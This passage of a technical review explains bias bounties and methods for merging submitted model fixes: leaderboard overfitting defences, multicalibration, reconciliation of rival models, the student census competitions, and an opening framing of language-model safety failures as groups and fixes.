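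With k submissions, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas the majority attack can raise an ordinary leaderboard's error in proportion to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest. The Ladder changed the top ten only slightly, and the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to honest competitors, but that contest had little overfitting for it to prevent.

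*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting on small test sets. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the Ladder needs a larger test set when a participant holds more accounts. Extra accounts don't help against a bounty's shared model, because the same threshold applies to everyone. But the 2023 competition also kept a separate model for each team and scored all of these models on the same validation records, so extra accounts could have helped there.

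Owners of a bias bounty may also want to publish the error on every named group. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that feedback on several criteria weakens the Ladder's protection, because a submission can be the best in many different ways. In the worst case, once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the test set has to grow with √k instead of log k.

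Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models answers each question, then combined the rules that had done well. When the attacker saw an overall score only if it set a new record, the final combination ranked first on the test set but not on new data in 48.5 per cent of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When the attacker saw task-by-task scores for every submission that no earlier one had clearly beaten, this happened in 95.2 per cent of trials. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary developers run into this problem.

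Adding noise to the answers makes them depend less on any single record. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout compares an average on the training data with the same average on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst gets the training value. Otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout value plus some noise and uses up part of a fixed budget. In their simulation, this prevented the false 63 per cent and still let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 of the attributes carried real information.

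For a bounty, Globus-Harris and colleagues estimate that adding noise would shrink the required test set by a factor of √(1/ε), which is 10 at ε = 0.01. This estimate covers only how the requirement grows as ε shrinks and leaves out constant factors. With the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, an owner who wanted the same precision would need more than 600 billion records, though Dwork and colleagues don't intend those constants for direct use. Noise will also sometimes make the program reject a good fix for no reason the submitter can discover.

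Drawing a new test set after every acceptance is simpler. While the program keeps rejecting submissions, submitters learn nothing they couldn't have planned for, so a list written in advance covers all their attempts up to the next acceptance. With the same U, δ and ε, each set would need about 5.8 million records. Two hundred sets would total 1.2 billion, more than CertificateChecker's single set, but the owner collects a new set only after an acceptance, so a bounty with 20 acceptances would need about 120 million. A variant that needs less data saves the fresh data for the end. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this for prompt search in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, where they freeze a shortlist of candidates and score them on separate questions.

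Kaggle limits how often people may submit, and after the 2023 competition Globus-Harris and colleagues recommended a daily limit too. On an ordinary leaderboard, allowing a tenth as many submissions cuts the error from the majority attack to about a third. A limit matters much less under CertificateChecker, where going from 10,000 submissions to 1,000 shrinks the required test set by only 18 per cent. A better reason for a limit is that people will check their work before they submit it.

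Whichever method the owner chooses, the program should compare the two models on the same records. Suppose a fix corrects 15 answers in a test set of 1,000 and spoils 5, so that the error falls from 0.20 to 0.19. If the two error rates came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 0.018, and a gain of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. When both models are tested on the same records, only the 20 changed answers affect the difference. The standard error is then 0.0045, less than half the gain.

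Blum and Hardt use such a paired comparison in a version of the Ladder that needs no preset step size. It publishes a new score when the improvement exceeds one standard error. They describe the test as mainly heuristic because it ignores repeated testing and adaptation. Even without those problems, it would pass about 15 per cent of worthless submissions, so a bounty would need a threshold higher than one standard error.

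### Signs that checking has failed

The clearest sign of overfitting is that gains on the hidden test set vanish on a third dataset that the program never uses to give submitters feedback. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains that Kaggle's private leaderboard serves this purpose. In Kaggle's Higgs boson contest, which had almost 2,000 participants, Lubos Motl's team was first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the private one. The team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020).

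The 2023 bounty competition also had a third dataset. On the validation records, the shared model's error score was 48 points lower than that of the best team's own model (16,900 against 16,948). On the third dataset, its lead was only 1.8 points. All the leading models did worse on the third dataset, so its records were probably harder. But the shared model's error score rose by 110 points, while those of the top ten teams' models rose by 41 to 79. The shared model still finished first, but much of its lead on the validation records probably came from fitting those records.

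A weaker sign is that accepted gains cluster just above the threshold. Large chance gains are much rarer than small ones. If the threshold is three standard errors above zero, more than four in five of the worthless fixes that pass clear it by less than half a standard error. Real improvements can cluster there too, because late gains are small and a submitter bundling groups may stop adding them as soon as the bundle passes.

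The owner can distinguish real gains from chance gains by measuring the accepted fixes again on the third dataset. Real gains should mostly persist there, while chance gains should average about zero. This works only if the owner does it rarely, because repeatedly using the dataset to decide which fixes stay in the model turns it into another reused test set.

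## Other update rules that guarantee improvement

ListUpdate requires a group and a model that performs better on it. Several related methods require less evidence, such as a group for which predictions are too low on average, and still guarantee an improvement. But they may improve a measure other than the number of wrong answers, and they protect groups differently.

### Prepend and sleeping experts

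Tosh and Hsu's Prepend merges fixes exactly as ListUpdate does, but finds the fixes itself instead of taking submissions. The owner lists the groups and the candidate models beforehand. In each round, the program searches all pairs of a group and a model for the one whose improvement most exceeds a tolerance set for its group, and puts that pair at the front of the list. It stops when no pair's improvement exceeds the tolerance. Groups need no separate repairs, because a pair that later entries have overridden is still available and can return to the front.

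The *excess error* on a group is the amount by which the finished model's error exceeds that of the best candidate for the group. Let m be the number of training records in the group, γ the smallest group's share of the data, and N the number of possible pairs. Tosh and Hsu prove that Prepend's excess error is at most on the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log N}{\gamma\, m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The cube root comes from the length of the list. Suppose the program runs until the excess error on the smallest group is ε. Each round lowers overall error by at least γε, so there are at most 1/(γε) rounds. Every entry is a choice among N pairs, and a longer list has more ways to fit noise. The gap between measured and true error on the group is roughly the square root of (entries × log N)/m. Setting that gap equal to ε gives ε³ = log N/(γm). CertificateChecker's bound contains 1/ε³ for the same reason.

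An owner who cared about only one group could train on that group alone, and the excess error would shrink with the square root of m. Tosh and Hsu nearly match this rate for all groups at once by using *sleeping experts*. In this problem, a learner answers a series of questions with advice from a panel of experts, only some of whom are awake for each question. The learner tries to do nearly as well as each expert on the questions for which that expert was awake.

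Tosh and Hsu treat every pair (g, h) as an expert that is awake only when g(x) = 1. The program goes through the training records one at a time, choosing among the awake experts with probabilities that depend on their past performance. It then uses the correct answer to shift probability towards the experts that did well. It saves the probabilities at every record. To answer a new input, it picks one of the saved sets of probabilities at random, uses it to draw an awake expert, and gives that expert's prediction.

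Halving the excess error takes four times as much data with this method and eight times as much with Prepend. For 100 groups, 1,000 candidate models and a smallest group of 5 per cent, the published constants imply that this method needs about 220 million records to guarantee an excess error of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, while Prepend needs about 70 billion. Nobody would plan a dataset around these worst-case figures, but they suggest how much more data Prepend might need when some groups are small.

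In return, the owner of a decision list can trace any answer to the entry that produced it. With sleeping experts, the same person could get a different answer if they asked again, which would be hard to defend in a lending decision.

The tradeoff disappears if, for each group, some candidate makes no errors on it. The owner can then train one model per group and answer each input by a vote among the models for the groups it belongs to. Each model is correct on every training record in its group, so the vote is also correct on those records, and the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/m. The owner can rarely count on this condition in a bounty, since most fixes leave some errors.

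### Correcting a bias without a submitted model

When a model predicts probabilities, a submitter can prove that it is wrong by finding a group whose average outcome differs from the model's average prediction for that group. The submitter doesn't need to train a better model, because the program can correct the existing one by adding the difference, b, to every prediction in the group.

To see why this helps, take one person with prediction f and outcome y, which is 0 or 1. The squared error before the correction is (f − y)², and afterwards it is (f + b − y)². It falls by

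$$(f-y)^2-(f+b-y)^2 = 2b\,(y-f)-b^2.$$

Over the group, y − f averages b, so squared error there falls by 2b² − b² = b² on average. Nothing changes outside the group, so if the group has weight μ, overall squared error falls by μb².

Suppose a group contains 200 of the 2,000 people in a dataset. The model gives half of the group a probability of 0.4, and 40 per cent of that half have the outcome. It gives the other half 0.6, but all of them have the outcome. The group's average prediction is 0.5 and its average outcome is 0.7, so b is 0.2. Adding 0.2 to all 200 predictions lowers squared error on the group from 0.20 to 0.16 and overall squared error by 0.10 × 0.2² = 0.004.

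With squared error as the loss, this is an ordinary certificate in which the fix is f + b and Δ is b². Squaring makes small biases hard to report. At a minimum gain of 0.01, a bias of 0.2 counts only if the group contains at least a quarter of all inputs. The program must also estimate b from data. If the estimate is off by e, the loss falls by μ(b² − e²), so the patch still helps as long as the error is smaller than the bias.

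The guarantee covers squared error but not yes-or-no decisions. In the example, the 100 people at 0.4 already had the right probability, and the patch moves them to 0.6. If the owner predicts "yes" above 0.5, wrong decisions among these people rise from 40 to 60. The other 100 were already getting the right decision, so the patch makes decisions worse overall.

A finer patch avoids this damage. Predictions of 0.4 have no bias, while predictions of 0.6 have a bias of 0.4. Correcting only the predictions of 0.6 lowers overall squared error by 0.05 × 0.4² = 0.008, twice as much as before. The coarse patch is the kind used to achieve *multiaccuracy*, which requires the average prediction to match the average outcome in each group. The finer patch is the kind used to achieve multicalibration, which requires a match at every level of prediction within each group.

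*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to prevent a kind of discrimination that ordinary calibration permits. A lender could predict the same chance of repayment for every member of a disadvantaged community, equal to the community's average repayment rate. These predictions would be calibrated on the community, but they would underestimate members who were almost certain to repay. Under multicalibration, if a function in the chosen collection can identify those members, the predictions for them must also be right on average.

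Their algorithm repeatedly finds a group and a prediction level where the model is biased and corrects the bias. They prove that the result can have a squared error within 6α of the best model in any comparison class, where α is the permitted bias, so the protection reduces accuracy only slightly. But they also prove that the search is hard in the worst case, because it is equivalent to finding a rule that does slightly better than guessing on noisy labels, a problem with no known efficient solution for many collections of groups.

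*Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) automates the search with an auditor, a simple learning algorithm that tries to predict the model's errors from the inputs. If the auditor's output correlates strongly enough with the errors, the method shifts the model's predictions to reduce those errors. Each update lowers cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and this limits the number of updates.

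They also prove a weak "do-no-harm" guarantee. On a sufficiently large group that the auditor can check, the share of wrong classifications can rise to at most three times its old value plus 4β, where β is a tolerance. They consider this bound very pessimistic and expect no increase in practice.

Their own experiment on faces did show one. They trained a network to classify gender and audited it without telling the auditor anyone's race or gender. On one test set, the error fell from 23.1 to 11.3 per cent for women but rose from 0.7 to 3.2 per cent for men, who were 79 per cent of the set. The published table shows the overall error falling from 5.4 to 4.1 per cent, although its figures for men and women imply a fall to 4.9. On a more balanced set, the error fell from 39.8 to 12.5 per cent for darker-skinned women but rose from 0.4 to 1.8 per cent for men. Retraining the network's last two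 layers on the same 855 audit images gave a lower overall error on that set, 2.2 per cent against 3.9, but requires access to the network's internals.

ListUpdate's repairs could not have protected the men either, because a group function may use only the input, and here a function that picked out the men would already be a perfect gender classifier. The patches reduced one kind of mistake but increased another, and no rule based on groups of inputs can guarantee that this won't happen when the people harmed are defined by the correct label.

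### Two models that disagree

A participant may have a rival model without knowing where it does better. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) show in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that disagreement between the two models identifies a place where at least one of them can be improved.

Suppose the predictions differ by more than ε on a share α of inputs. On some of these the first model's prediction is higher, and on the rest the second's is. One of these two regions must have a weight of at least α/2. Within it, the models' average predictions differ by at least ε, so the true average can't be closer than ε/2 to both. At least one model therefore has a bias of ε/2 or more, and correcting it lowers that model's squared error by at least

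$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\alpha\epsilon^2}{8}.$$

If the models disagree by more than 0.2 on 5 per cent of inputs, the guaranteed fall is 0.00025. Their algorithm, Reconcile, measures the true average on labelled data, corrects the more clearly mistaken model, and repeats until the models disagree on less than a share α of inputs. Neither model may have trained on these data. Reconcile rounds each correction to a grid, which limits how many different models it can produce and so how far it can overfit.

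The advantage for a bounty is that the program finds the group and computes the fix. But the mistaken model may be the submitter's, and then the owner's model does not improve in that round.

Roth and colleagues guarantee that the reconciled models will mostly agree, but not that they will be right. Suppose it rains on half of all days, following a fixed but unknown schedule. If two forecasters both say 50 per cent every day, neither gives the other a reason to change. Roth and colleagues also discuss Kasey, one of the 1 per cent of people on whom the reconciled models still disagree. The method can't settle his case, but because such cases are rare, they suggest that an institution could send them to a panel of experts or use the more favourable prediction.

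Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the first empirical test in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, applying Reconcile 4,517 times to pairs of models for five datasets, covering outcomes such as income, credit and reoffending. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theory allowed between 344 and 5,256. It nearly always removed the disagreement completely.

They also used it to merge many models, one after another. The result was more accurate than a majority vote and stayed accurate when they replaced some models with random predictors. For regression, however, simple averaging did much better, with a squared error 0.13 lower. The order of merging also affected the result, as it does for ListUpdate. On one income dataset, two orders gave final errors of 0.155 and 0.146.

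Behzad and colleagues prove that if one model is accurate on a minority group, the other will also be accurate on that group after reconciliation, up to a slack of √(4ε + 3α). The group's weight must be at least as large as the slack. With their experimental settings of ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the slack is 0.97, so the group would have to make up at least 97 per cent of the population. The guarantee becomes useful only with far smaller tolerances, which need more data.

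Even close predictions can lead to different decisions. If a hospital treats patients whose predicted probability is above 0.5, it would treat a patient under a model that predicts 0.51 but not under one that predicts 0.49. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) extends the method so that the two models also agree on the best action for almost everyone.

### Patching a language model's confidence score

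*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) applies multicalibration patches to a score that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. The patches change only this score, not the model or its answers. An operator can use a better score to decide when to attach a warning or withhold an answer.

Fedorova and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer questions from four benchmarks. In a separate call, they asked it whether each answer was correct and computed the starting score from the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". Earlier work had grouped answers by topic to correct such scores. Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's written reasoning. They defined each group by one of ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty or treated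 several answers as plausible. A larger model, Gemma4-31B, read each reasoning text and answered the questions.

Computer-security answers show why this can help. Among those with a score between 70 and 80 per cent, the average score was 76.1 per cent and 74.7 per cent were correct, so the score looked well calibrated, but only because two biases cancelled out. Scores were too high when the reasoning included several serious candidate answers, where only 50.0 per cent were correct, and too low for the rest, where 90.6 per cent were correct.

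Adding the reasoning groups lowered squared error on new questions in all four benchmarks:

| Squared error of the score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any patch | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Patched by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Patched by topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning groups | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

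Most of the improvement over the raw score came from corrections that didn't use groups. Applying a single correction to each score level reduced the error on MMLU to 0.137.

The patches depend on the questions used to fit them. Qwen3-8B answered 21 per cent of PopQA questions correctly and 83 per cent of MMLU questions. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted the patches on PopQA and applied them to MMLU, the squared error was 0.269, worse than with no patch. The patches improved on the raw score in the other eleven combinations of benchmarks.

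They also tested a score for whether a reply is unsafe, using stored replies that people had labelled. Patching by topic gave a squared error of 0.107. Adding the ten reasoning groups lowered it only to 0.106, and adding five more questions about safety reasoning lowered it to 0.102. But calibration error on the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106, though both figures are uncertain. An operator worried about one dangerous topic might reasonably prefer the simpler version.

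Adding groups can also make the final squared error higher, even though every patch lowers it. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common inputs, whose true probabilities are 1, 0 and 0.6 and whose predictions are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains the first two inputs, the program corrects both and squared error falls from 0.56 to 0.13. If a second group contains all three inputs, the largest immediate gain comes from moving both predictions of 0.2 to their average outcome, 0.8. All three predictions are then 0.8, so the program can no longer distinguish the inputs by their predictions. The remaining biases are too small to trigger another patch, and the error stays at 0.32.

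In work on *boosting*, which combines many weak rules into a strong one, Globus-Harris and others proved in 2023 that multicalibration over a class of rules guarantees a Bayes-optimal model exactly when the class satisfies a weak-learning condition, according to Fedorova and colleagues. Roughly, wherever a better prediction is possible, some rule in the class must do slightly better than a constant. The topic and reasoning groups are not guaranteed to be rich enough to meet this condition.

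These patches all correct a model's numerical outputs. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists how to define an efficient and meaningful notion of calibration for generative models as an open question.

### Choosing a rule

| Rule | Evidence required | What falls | What groups get | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListUpdate with repairs | A group and a better model for it | Average loss, by μΔ | Error close to the lowest that any earlier version had on a named group | Outsiders keep finding new groups and can train fixes |
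| Prepend | A better pair from lists fixed in advance | Average loss, by μΔ | Error close to the best candidate's, at a cube-root rate | The owner knows the groups and wants a model that is easy to inspect |
| Sleeping experts | Groups and candidate models fixed in advance | Excess error on every group as data accumulate | Error close to the best candidate's, at a square-root rate | Data on small groups are scarce and random answers are acceptable |
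| Multiaccuracy patch | A group with a biased average prediction | Squared error, by μb², or cross-entropy in Multiaccuracy Boost | Correct average predictions, but possibly more wrong decisions | Submitters can find a bias but can't train a fix |
| Multicalibration patch | A group and a prediction level with a bias | Squared error, by μb² | Correct averages at each prediction level | People act on the probability itself, as with a confidence score |
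| Reconcile | A rival model that often disagrees | Squared error of at least one model | Similar average predictions from both models on large groups | Two models seem equally good but treat many people differently |

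## How people and algorithms have searched for fixes

The rules for checking and merging submissions are the same wherever a submission comes from, and they don't help anyone find one. Globus-Harris and colleagues proposed two programs that search for a group and a fix, and tested one of them on census data. They also ran the bounty with two classes of students, who could use any method. The mostly automated methods did worse, though those results date from 2022 and 2023.

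### Two automated searches

The first program trains a single classifier that answers 0, 1 or "defer", which leaves the decision to the current model f. The group g is the set of inputs on which the classifier doesn't defer, and the fix h gives the classifier's answers on those inputs, so one training run produces both parts of a submission.

The training uses a cost for each labelled record:

| What the classifier does | Cost |
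|---|---|
| Defers, or gives the same answer as f | 0 |
| Gives the right answer where f is wrong | −1 |
| Gives the wrong answer where f is right | 1 |

Suppose the classifier answers on 200 of 1,000 records. It agrees with f on 150 of them, corrects f on 35, and replaces a right answer with a wrong one on 15. The total cost is 15 − 35 = −20, or −0.02 per record, and the gain of the pair (g, h) is 0.02. The average cost is always the negative of the gain, so the classifier with the lowest cost gives the certificate with the highest gain. Standard training software can search for that classifier but may not find it.

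The second program suits a submitter who has already chosen a type of group and a type of model. It starts from an arbitrary group and fix, then alternates between two steps. First it keeps the group and trains the fix that makes the fewest errors on the group's members. Then it keeps that fix and trains a new group function, using only the records where the fix and f disagree, to predict 1 if the fix is right and 0 if f is right. It stops when a round raises the gain by less than ε, which happens within 2/ε rounds.

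Both steps are ordinary classification problems, but the program can stop at a poor pair of group and fix. Suppose one fix works only on group A, with a gain of 0.01, and another works only on group B, with a gain of 0.03. A program that starts with A picks the fix for A, finds that A is the best group for that fix, and stops. It would have to change the group and the fix together to reach the better pair.

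### Why no search can always succeed

Twenty yes-or-no attributes can be combined into more than a million groups, and checking the attributes one at a time can miss the groups where a model does worst. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no black women.

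"Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering" proves that finding a group with an unusual acceptance rate or false-positive rate is as hard as the learning problem behind multicalibration, which is to find a rule that does slightly better than guessing. If a classifier accepts half of everyone but far more than half of some group, membership in that group predicts the classifier's decisions better than a coin flip. Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions better than a coin flip picks out people with an unusual acceptance rate. So an efficient auditor would also be an efficient learner. Under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient learner works on all data, even for groups as simple as "has all of these attributes".

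The same difficulty applies to finding certificates. Suppose f answers "no" for everyone and the fix answers "yes" for everyone. The gain on a group g is then the share of all inputs that are in g and labeled "yes", minus the share that are in g and labeled "no". The g with the highest gain is the one that best predicts the labels, so a search that always found it would solve the hard learning problem.

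These proofs show only that there are some datasets on which every efficient search fails. Kearns and colleagues audited a real crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, using a simple method, linear regression, to look for groups. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how well a search does on census records.

### The census experiments

Globus-Harris and colleagues used 2018 census records to predict employment in New York, income in Oregon, health coverage in Texas and travel time to work in Florida. The four datasets had between 21,918 and 196,966 records. In each dataset, they introduced 11 groups one at a time: six racial categories, two sexes and three age bands. They trained a fix for each group on four fifths of the records and checked it on the rest. The smallest group, Floridians of two or more races, had 290 members, so only about 58 were available for checking.

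Repairs were common on these datasets. When the researchers reordered the New York groups, the program rejected the fixes for men and women but accepted new ones for white people, Asian people, middle-aged people and people of two or more races. So whether a submitter can find an improvement for a group depends partly on what others have already submitted.

Tests of the "defer" classifier used income data from 13 states. One decision tree, seven questions deep, predicted the penalty for answering 0, and another predicted the penalty for answering 1. The classifier gave the answer with the lower predicted penalty, or deferred if both predicted penalties were above zero. The search generally stopped after two to five rounds.

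Across the 143 combinations of a state and a demographic group, the automated search left an average error 0.018 higher than introducing the 11 groups one by one. The automated search did better for five of the groups, including women, young people and Black people. The researchers call this "only a slight win" for the named groups. The 0.018 difference is much larger than most of the gains students later made, but the comparison favours the named groups because the automated search wasn't designed to help them in particular. It's unclear why the search stopped so early, but there may have been little left to find, or the search may have been unable to find it using small trees.

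### One team's fifteen updates

In the 2022 class exercise, each of the 36 teams received a notebook with one of two census datasets, some search tools and its own copy of the model. No team could build on another's fixes.

Nearly all the most successful teams combined manual work with automation. Many wrote programs that scanned one column of the data, or a few together, for values on which the model did badly, and then trained a fix for the people with those values. Teams that used purely algorithmic methods, similar to the two searches above, reduced the error less. Scanning works on census data because each column has a meaning. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that it wouldn't work on images, where the input is only a grid of pixels.

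The team whose fixes for men and women appeared in the first section made 13 more updates. The table shows seven of the 15.

| Update | Group | Found | Weight | Fall in the group's error | Overall error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men | Manually | 0.5238 | 0.1133 | 0.2203 |
| 2 | Women | Manually | 0.4762 | 0.1061 | 0.1698 |
| 3 | Non-white people aged 17 to 24 | Manually | 0.0526 | 0.0032 | 0.1696 |
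| 4 | People over 30 working unpaid in a family business | Automatically | 0.0021 | 0.0806 | 0.1694 |
| 7 | Supervisors of office and administrative staff | Automatically | 0.0074 | 0.0413 | 0.1683 |
| 12 | People born in California, Mexico or Southeast Asia, mostly medical technicians | Manually | 0.0255 | 0.0094 | 0.1671 |
| 15 | People picked out by a classifier trained on the model's errors | Automatically | 0.0009 | 0.2400 | 0.1668 |

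Overall error fell by 0.1128, from 0.2796 to 0.1668. The first two updates account for 0.1098 of that drop, or 97 per cent. Automated methods found ten of the 15 groups but contributed only 0.0020 of the drop. The team replaced the weak starting model manually, when large gains were easy, and used automation mostly afterwards, so these results don't show that people search better than programs.

For the office supervisors, multiplying the weight by the improvement gives 0.0074 × 0.0413 = 0.0003, which matches the fall in overall error from 0.1686 to 0.1683. For the medical technicians, the product is 0.0002, but the overall error fell by 0.0004, from 0.1675 to 0.1671, which is more than rounding can explain. A repair made in the same step might account for the rest.

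The last group was tiny. Its error fell from 0.56 to 0.32, consistent with 14 and then 8 mistakes among 25 people. The other rows are consistent with a holdout set of about 29,300 records, so the final update probably added six correct answers. Some or all of those six could be due to chance, since the software had no protection against overfitting.

### The shared model of 2023

In the 2023 competition, teams could build on each other's work. The 139 students had to predict incomes of up to $100,000 in the southern United States, using 485,906 records. Course staff gave them 70 per cent of the records for training, and kept 15 per cent to validate submissions and 15 per cent as a final test set.

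The program tried each submission on both the shared model and the team's own model. The shared model began as a fairly accurate *gradient-boosted* model, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Each team's own model began as a single tree with one question.

The students made 6,914 submissions, of which 3,137 came from one team that had automated a brute-force search. The program merged 20 submissions into the shared model, and the first seven came from a single team. The paper gives the number of teams as both 45 and 46, and the number of accepted updates as both 19 and 20. The figure of 19 may leave out an update from the brute-force team, which Globus-Harris and colleagues excluded from their analysis of methods.

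In that analysis, the program accepted 25.8 per cent of manual submissions and 13.6 per cent of automated ones. The shared model's 20 acceptances would be only about half a per cent of the remaining 3,777 submissions, so these rates must mostly count updates to the teams' own models, which were much easier to improve.

The evidence against automation is weak for the shared model. Automated methods produced 22 per cent of all submissions and 3 of the 19 accepted updates (16 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance with so few updates. Automation looks better without the brute-force team, which submitted almost as much as all the others combined. No team had more than 42 updates accepted.

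On the final test set, the shared model had an error of 17,010.49 and the best team's own model had 17,012.32. The paper calls this a squared error, but the students' assignment sheet refers to *root* mean squared error. That makes more sense, because a mean squared error of 17,010 would mean predictions were typically wrong by only $130, rather than about $17,000. On that reading, the shared model's error was about $1.83 lower, or a hundredth of one per cent.

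A margin this small could be due to the choice of test records. For two models with similar errors, the standard error of the gap is roughly the typical difference between their predictions divided by about 270, the square root of the number of test records. If the predictions typically differed by $500, the standard error would be $1.85, as large as the margin. Globus-Harris and colleagues report that the leading models made substantially different predictions for many people, and they acknowledge that a single competition can't support statistical conclusions.

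They also argue that the shared model could win only because it combined the work of several teams. But it had a better starting point than any team's own model, which may explain some of its success. A fairer comparison would have been with an average of the best teams' models, since Kaggle winners often combine models this way. The competition does show that a program can merge patches from eleven teams without an engineer and produce a model about as accurate as the best team's.

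There is better evidence that specialized fixes were useful. One team settled on replacing its whole model each time and finished fifth among the teams. When the shared model accepted such replacements late in the competition, each one triggered repairs, because earlier fixes still did better on their own groups. The improvements for named groups also held up on the final test set, except in two small groups, one with less than 1 per cent of the records and the other with less than 0.1 per cent.

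### Lessons for running a bounty

In the competition, the brute-force team's submissions also created such a long queue that other teams had to wait for their results, in effect an accidental denial-of-service attack. Globus-Harris and colleagues would prevent this with a limit on each team's total submissions as well as the daily limit.

Security is harder because the owner has to run strangers' code on the hidden data. In the competition, students uploaded their models to cloud storage and sent links through the code-hosting site GitHub. The server downloaded the models into a *container*, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. A second container, with no internet access, scanned them for suspicious instructions and ran them once. If a model passed, the first container loaded it and measured its gain.

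The first container could reach the internet and held the other teams' files, so a malicious model that got past the scan could in principle have damaged those files or sent out the hidden labels. The organizers admit that they couldn't remove this risk entirely and relied partly on being able to trace an attack to a student and lower that student's grade. An open bounty has no such deterrent, so its owner should also run the scoring step offline and let only the predictions out.

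The server's checks also often rejected honest students' models with a "security" error if the students had used a different version of Python or of a software package. Giving everyone the same ready-made software environment would avoid this.

Some students defined their groups wrongly. Twenty-two teams made 95 submissions using the column for hearing difficulty, and all of them picked out people *without* hearing difficulty, who make up about 98 per cent of the dataset. The census codes "yes" as 1 and "no" as 2, which the students may have misread. In another 42 submissions, a complicated formula included everybody, for example because it contained "male or female". Showing submitters what share of the data their group covers before the test would expose both mistakes without using hidden labels.

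Students also confused groups that earn less with groups whose income the model predicts badly. When they used sex to define a group, they chose women 96 per cent of the time, and many wrote in their reports that discrimination affects pay. But a model that takes sex as an input can already learn that women earn less on average. A separate fix helps only if the group has another pattern that the model has missed.

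### Newer tools

Language models can now do some of the work that students did by hand. In *From Residuals to Reasons* (Rezaei and Krishnan, 2026), language-model agents read the records where a base model makes its largest errors, propose an explanation, and write a formula to correct the predictions. They then revise the formula using the records where it still fails.

One task was to predict how much protein a test-tube reaction produces. The base model, a linear regression, underestimated the yield when two ingredients were both plentiful, so the agents added a term that multiplied the two amounts. After further corrections, the share of variation that the model explained rose from 0.41 to 0.65. When the researchers asked the same language model to predict the yields directly, it reached only 0.35.

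Rezaei and Krishnan's method improved its base model on all nine datasets. On Adult Income, a task similar to the students', the F1 score for the rarer income class rose from 0.498 to 0.720. F1 combines how many of the class's members a model finds with how often its picks are right. The method beat the strongest competing automated method on five of eight real datasets, but none of those leads was statistically significant. TabPFN, a model pretrained for tables, did better on Adult Income. To use the method in a bounty, a submitter would have to choose a group for each correction or submit the correction for the whole dataset.

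Many other tools find failing groups without repairing them. *CB-SLICE* (2026) reports that earlier tools for image classifiers recovered well-known failures with high precision. That is an easier test than finding unknown failures. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard evaluation or agreed list of true failures to compare results with.

Some researchers still favour the mixture of human and automated work that succeeded in the 2022 class. *GH-ESD* (2025), which covers vision models, warns that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete and calls for closer integration with human reasoning. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Wald and colleagues tested a combined method on toxic comment classification. A program selects errors that probably belong together, and an annotator checks whether they share a pattern. For several groups, the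 method achieved competitive accuracy with only 2 to 10 per cent of the available information about which comments belonged to the group.

Text presents a further problem because it has no columns to scan. Early tools relied on descriptive data attached to each example, which may not include the category that matters (*BehaviorBox*, 2025). *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) starts from a list of possible categories, uses half of the examples to select those that seem to go with a higher or lower error rate, and confirms them on the other half.

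Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, first attempted 160 questions that required it to look up a code in linked tables. It failed on 65 per cent of questions with a long chain of lookups but only 7.5 per cent of those with a short one, and the method confirmed this difference. The method confirmed nothing on samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks.

The model may still have had weak spots on the benchmarks. In simulations with samples of the same sizes, the method confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10 per cent of the time. Repantis and colleagues needed a gap of about 36 points or more to confirm a difference in 80 per cent of simulations. A bounty for a language model would need far more scored examples than this to detect moderate failures, before anyone tried to fix them.

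## Stating a language model's safety failure as a group, a fix and a loss

To run this kind of bounty on a language model, the owner has to decide what counts as an input, a group, a fix and a loss.

| Part | Income predictor | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input, x | A census record | A prompt or a whole conversation |
| Model, f | A function that returns one prediction | A random source of responses |
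| Group, g | A test on the record | A test on the prompt, run before the model responds |
| Fix, h | Another predictor | Another way of responding, such as a different model or a standard refusal |
| Loss, ℓ | 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one | A judge's score for the response, from 0 to 1 |

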